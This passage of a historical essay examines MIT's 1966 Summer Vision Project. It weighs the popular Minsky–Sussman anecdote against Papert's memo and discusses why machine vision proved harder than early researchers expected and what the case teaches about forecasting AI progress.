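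Combining such evidence was a separate problem. David Perkins was working on stereo vision, in which a program could match two views directly or first use SEE to find the objects in each. Project MAC's report for 1967–68 recommends a mixture of the two methods, which it says would bring the new difficulty of handling data of different kinds and "varied degrees of reliability". In *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, Minsky and Papert (1972) wrote that even practical guidelines for programs that consult each other in this way were "still in their infancies". Horn's revised account of the line finder, from December 1973, says that the program used no higher-level understanding of the blocks world.

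### The position in 1973

The group's robot had improved as well. In its report for 1967–68, Project MAC announced a demonstration for 1969 in which a robot would examine a structure and build a copy. In their 1973 proposal, Minsky and Papert described earlier demonstrations in which a machine handled several blocks that partly hid one another, as it would need to do to copy most structures. They called their vision system the most powerful available for its narrow task of analysing single views of flat-sided solids.

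That task was still narrower than Papert's list for the summer of 1966. The system could deal only with uniform, flat surfaces, so it could not handle balls, cylinders or printed cigarette packs. It generally used light intensity alone. Minsky and Papert described using colour as an "imminent" advance, although the 1966 plan had included colour filters in its first stage. They had previously treated shadows as complications to minimise, but now hoped to use them as information.

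Minsky and Papert's next major goal was a machine that could find and replace a faulty diode on a circuit board when instructed in ordinary English. For this they needed to extend the vision system to objects with curves, highlights, colours, stripes and shadows. Another goal was a robot that could make a cup of instant coffee. They did not set a date for either, but wrote that they would be surprised if any of their goals "took as much as three years".

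## How the project became the standard example of underestimating perception

In the best-known version of the story, Minsky asked an undergraduate, Gerald Sussman, to spend the summer of 1966 "linking a camera to a computer" and making the computer describe what it saw. Szeliski (2011) quoted this version in his textbook *Computer Vision* and added that "the problem is slightly more difficult than that".

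### Where the story came from

Szeliski took the quotation from *Mind as Machine*, Margaret Boden's 2006 history of cognitive science, and noted that Boden had cited Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI. The earliest source in this chain was therefore published 27 years after the project. Crevier may well have heard the story from someone who had been at MIT, but Boden and Szeliski add no independent evidence, since each relied on an earlier book. Szeliski also corrected the story in a footnote, which says that Papert wrote the memo and that "a whole cohort of students" took part.

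Many people know the story from "Tasks", a 2014 strip of the webcomic xkcd. In the strip, a programmer needs a few hours to make an app check whether a user is in a national park, but a research team and five years to make it check whether a photo shows a bird. In the hover text, Minsky gives the vision problem to "a couple of undergrads" and expects them to solve it by the end of the summer.

| Version | Who set the task | Who was to do it | The task |
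|---|---|---|---|
| Boden, quoted by Szeliski | Minsky | Sussman | Link a camera to a computer and have it describe what it saw |
| xkcd | Minsky | A couple of undergraduates | Identify the objects in a scene with a camera |
| Sweeney | MIT | Undergraduates | Recognise objects in an image |
| Papert's memo | Papert | Eleven named people, of whom between one and five were undergraduates | Divide a picture into regions, describe them, and name objects from a known vocabulary |

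The popular versions are right that Sussman was an undergraduate with a leading part, that the plan covered one summer, and that the system was supposed to name what it saw. But Papert did not mention Minsky in the memo, and nobody needed to link a camera to a computer, because the group's robot had already used a camera to find and pick up a cube.

The memo does not rule out that Minsky once said something like this to Sussman. The two men running the group often talked to students, and such conversations leave no written record. By July 7, however, the group had planned a team project that would start with simple scenes.

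### Minsky's reported reply

When Sweeney sent the popular version to a university mailing list in 2016, Matthew Turk, a computer scientist on the list, replied that the group had not been so naive, as he had heard from Minsky in a class. According to Turk, the memo described a specific early project, not object recognition in general, let alone all of computer vision, and Minsky had put Sussman in charge to bring "fresh eyes" to the group and shake things up.

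This recollection is secondhand, and Turk did not date the class. Minsky also had an obvious interest in the answer, since the story makes him look foolish. In his 1983 preface to the memos, he warned that his memories of those years showed "the ways things must have been" as much as how they really were.

Better support comes from the 1966 Project MAC report, in which Minsky wrote that the analysis of real scenes would occupy the group "for an indefinite period". The popular story did not yet exist, so he was not responding to it. Turk also pointed to the memo's stated goal of "a significant part of a visual system", which is less than a complete one. In 1968 the group was still presenting the work as hard. MIT Technology Review's *The tricky challenge of making machines that see*, a reprint of an article from that year, describes combining the robot's vision with its other abilities as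 one of the project's most difficult aims.

Turk's account fits Papert's timetable less well. The plain shapes planned for July were a specific goal, but in August the system was supposed to name objects from an open-ended list, "tools, cups, etc." That is fairly close to general object recognition, even if Papert would have accepted a small vocabulary. Papert's memo gives no reason for choosing Sussman as coordinator, so Minsky is the only source for the "fresh eyes" part of the account.

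Minsky was probably right that nobody in charge expected to finish vision in a summer, but the group still badly underestimated how long its chosen part of the problem would take. In 1973 its system could not handle the cylinders planned for July 1966, let alone the cups planned for August. The plan had allowed about eight weeks, and more than forty times as long had passed. The group had worked on other things in those years, so the delay doesn't measure how much effort the problem took.

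### Why vision looked easier than it was

General-purpose vision turned out to be much harder to build than a championship chess program, and according to *Vision reanimated* (1995) there was "no consensus as to why this should be so". The usual explanations address two separate questions, why researchers expected vision to be easy and why it was hard.

David Marr, a neuroscientist who moved to MIT's AI Laboratory in the 1970s, focused mainly on the expectation that machine vision would be easy. In "The Philosophy and the Approach", the opening chapter of *Vision* (1982), he wrote that "in the 1960s almost no one realized that machine vision was difficult". He thought people had misjudged it because they are so good at seeing that they don't notice the work involved.

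Marr added that physiologists had already found nerve cells that respond to particular features, such as edges. People who had never tried to find edges in a picture did not realize that it could be difficult. According to a similar account in The New York Review of Books, AI researchers concluded from such findings that a machine could identify objects by matching shapes with stored images.

This fits MIT only in part. Papert wanted to match regions with stored descriptions, but he started from surfaces because he distrusted lines, and his colleagues had already tried to find edges with a real camera. Marr arrived years after the summer of 1966, so he did not witness what the group believed then. Minsky's report from that year is at least a partial exception to "almost no one".

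Marr's better criticism of the group's approach was that nobody had worked out exactly what a vision program needed to calculate. His example of a clear question, from Edwin Land and John McCann's 1971 work on colour, was how a program can separate changes in a surface from changes in the light. Their answer relied on the fact that light usually changes gradually across a scene, while the edge of an object or a patch of paint is often sharp. A program can therefore filter out the gradual changes and keep the rest. Marr later rejected this as a theory of human colour vision, but he admired it because Land and McCann had stated the problem, the assumption and the method.

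Horn, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Science of Image Understanding*, likewise wrote that image analysis had not proved a simple extension of a known part of computer science or optics. In 1966, Minsky had called the difficulty a matter of engineering rather than theory. If Marr and Horn were right, Minsky recognised that vision was difficult but was wrong about the kind of difficulty.

Part of the missing theory concerns ambiguity. Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, describe vision as working backwards from an image I to the state of the world W. Many different worlds can produce the same image, so a program also needs to consider which are likely. Bayes' rule combines the two:

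P(W | I) = P(I | W) × P(W) / P(I)

Here P(I | W) is the probability that a given world would produce the image, and P(W) is the probability of that world before anyone looks. Suppose an image shows a plain circle, and balls and cylinders are equally common. A ball looks like a circle from every direction, but a cylinder does so only when viewed from one end, say in 1 view out of 100. The probability that the object is a ball is then 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 99 per cent. Papert's rules could have listed both possibilities, but he included no way to weigh them. Someone would also have had to find the probabilities for cups, tools and cigarette packs under every kind of light.

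### Too little computing, or too few examples?

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that skills such as seeing feel easy because evolution has given people an enormous amount of machinery for them, while reasoning feels hard because it evolved recently and people have much less machinery for it. A researcher who judges how hard a task will be for a machine by how much effort it takes a person will therefore rank tasks in the wrong order.

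Moravec tried to quantify this, and Zadrozny (1996) summarised his figures in *Natural Language Processing*, in millions of instructions per second. The last column below roughly compares them with the AI Group's PDP-6. It assumes that the PDP-6 ran 400,000 instructions a second, one for each access to the large memory that the group expected in the summer of 1966.

| Task or system | Moravec's estimate (million instructions per second) | PDP-6 time for one second's work |
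|---|---|---|
| Following a white line in perfect light | 1 | 2.5 seconds |
| Simple road navigation | 10 | 25 seconds |
| Human retina | 1,000 | 42 minutes |
| Grandmaster chess | 10,000 | 7 hours |
| Human visual system | 1,000,000 | 29 days |

On these figures, human vision needs a hundred times as much computing as grandmaster chess, and the PDP-6 would have taken most of a month to process one second of it. The estimates are very rough, though, and Papert was not trying to match human sight. Recognizing a plain brick on a plain table takes far less computing, and a program analyzing a still scene can take an hour.

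Another explanation is that the group had no good way to learn from examples. Papert's system would recognise a cup only after someone had written a rule for cups. In the approach that Yuille and Kersten describe, people instead collect many images with the correct answers attached and choose a program with adjustable numbers. They then measure its average error,

(1/n) × [L(W₁, α(I₁)) + … + L(Wₙ, α(Iₙ))],

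where α(I) is the program's answer for image I, W is the correct answer, and L is the penalty for a mistake. A learning procedure changes the numbers to reduce the average. Nobody has to define a cup, or list the ways in which a highlight can split one, as long as the examples contain enough cups and highlights.

Szeliski's textbook *Computer Vision* reflects the growing importance of machine learning. In the 2011 edition, he wrote that researchers must make up for missing information with models from physics and probability. In the second edition (Szeliski, 2022), he added machine learning from large sets of examples.

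Running Papert's hand-written design on a modern computer with photographs of cups and cigarette packs could separate the explanations. If it worked well, slow machines were the main obstacle. The group's own results make this unlikely. Horn's line finder missed lines because neighbouring faces were almost equally bright, and a faster computer would have missed the same lines.

Researchers could test how much examples matter by keeping the computer and the learning method fixed and training the program on ten pictures, then a thousand, then a million. Separating the effect of examples from that of computing power is much harder in the historical record, because better learning also needed more computing. The PDP-6's new memory could barely hold one full picture, so a million labelled pictures would have been of little use to Sussman.

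If Marr's explanation is right, people who have tried to build vision programs should expect the work to take longer than people who haven't. The evidence from MIT is mixed. In 1966 Minsky expected the work to take an indefinite period, while Papert, with much the same experience, scheduled work on cups for August. After seven more years of work, when they knew that vision was difficult, both wrote that they would be surprised if any of their next goals took as much as three years. Ordinary optimism about schedules seems to explain this better than the ease of seeing does.

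### What the case says about forecasting

Szeliski used the story to illustrate early AI researchers' mistaken belief that logic and planning were harder than perception. He still met a version of this belief in 2011, when colleagues asked him for software to name everyone in their photos so that they could get on with the more "interesting" work. *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, makes the argument more broadly and lists the belief that easy things are easy and hard things are hard among four common fallacies about AI.

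Papert's plan is better evidence than most anecdotes that researchers underestimated the difficulty of perception. He wrote it before the work began and included dates, examples and names, so later readers can compare it with the results. He was also an expert with money, staff and a working robot, so his error is hard to dismiss as an outsider's.

The Summer Vision Project's plan was only one forecast, and people remember it because it went wrong. Minsky's group also planned to make a mechanical arm catch a ball and succeeded, but people rarely tell that story. Minsky described a related bias in 1983. Once a program could do something, people stopped thinking the task needed intelligence and credited the achievement to another field. His example was a program by James Slagle that solved college calculus problems in 1960. If people drop successes from the history of AI in this way but keep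 the failures, its forecasters will look worse than they were.

The Summer Vision Project shows that a large forecasting error was possible, but not how common such errors were. To find out, someone would have to collect all the forecasts from one place and period, including the dull ones, and count how many came true. Project MAC's annual reports would be a good place to start because they contain many plans for the following year.

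The case is also a poor guide to when a hard problem will become easy. In 2014, xkcd's bird detector was a good example of a nearly impossible task. Ten years later, Willison (2024), in *XKCD 1425 (Tasks) turns ten years old today*, called the same check "trivially easy". His list of tools included ResNet, a 2015 image-recognition network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A reader who concluded from the comic that vision always takes longer than expected would have been wrong within about a year. Willison thought the comic's main point still held, since people still struggle to tell an easy programming task from a very hard one.

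### The memo's goals today

Current systems can do what Papert wanted done by the end of August 1966, and they work on ordinary photographs instead of prepared scenes. They divide a picture into objects and background, and they name tools, cups and printed packets from a vocabulary far larger than he could have entered by hand.

Researchers reached Papert's primary goal, separating objects from their background, partly by giving up his idea of a region. Yuille and Kersten describe an influential 1984 method that assumed a picture was smooth within each region and changed abruptly at the boundary. That assumption is very close to Papert's "constant" surface properties and has the same trouble with a cigarette pack. A 1996 method allowed each region its own statistical pattern, so lettering or grain could be treated as part of one surface. Later programs learned from labelled examples where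 people would draw the boundaries. Szeliski wrote in 2022 that computers could outline most of the people and objects in a photograph "with moderate success".

Papert assumed a vocabulary of known objects, a limit that some researchers now want to remove. In *Towards Open World Detection*, Bulzan and Cernăzanu-Glăvan (2025) use the term "open world detection" for systems that find every object in a scene, including kinds that never appeared in their training. They also point out that separating the foreground perfectly would not be enough, because a program could do so without understanding anything in the scene.

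Machines do not yet see as dependably as people. Yuille and Kersten consider human vision the best standard for many tasks, although computers now do better at some. They note that programs often do badly on images that are very different from their training data. Papert's stages had a similar weakness because they depended on the kind of scene they were designed for.
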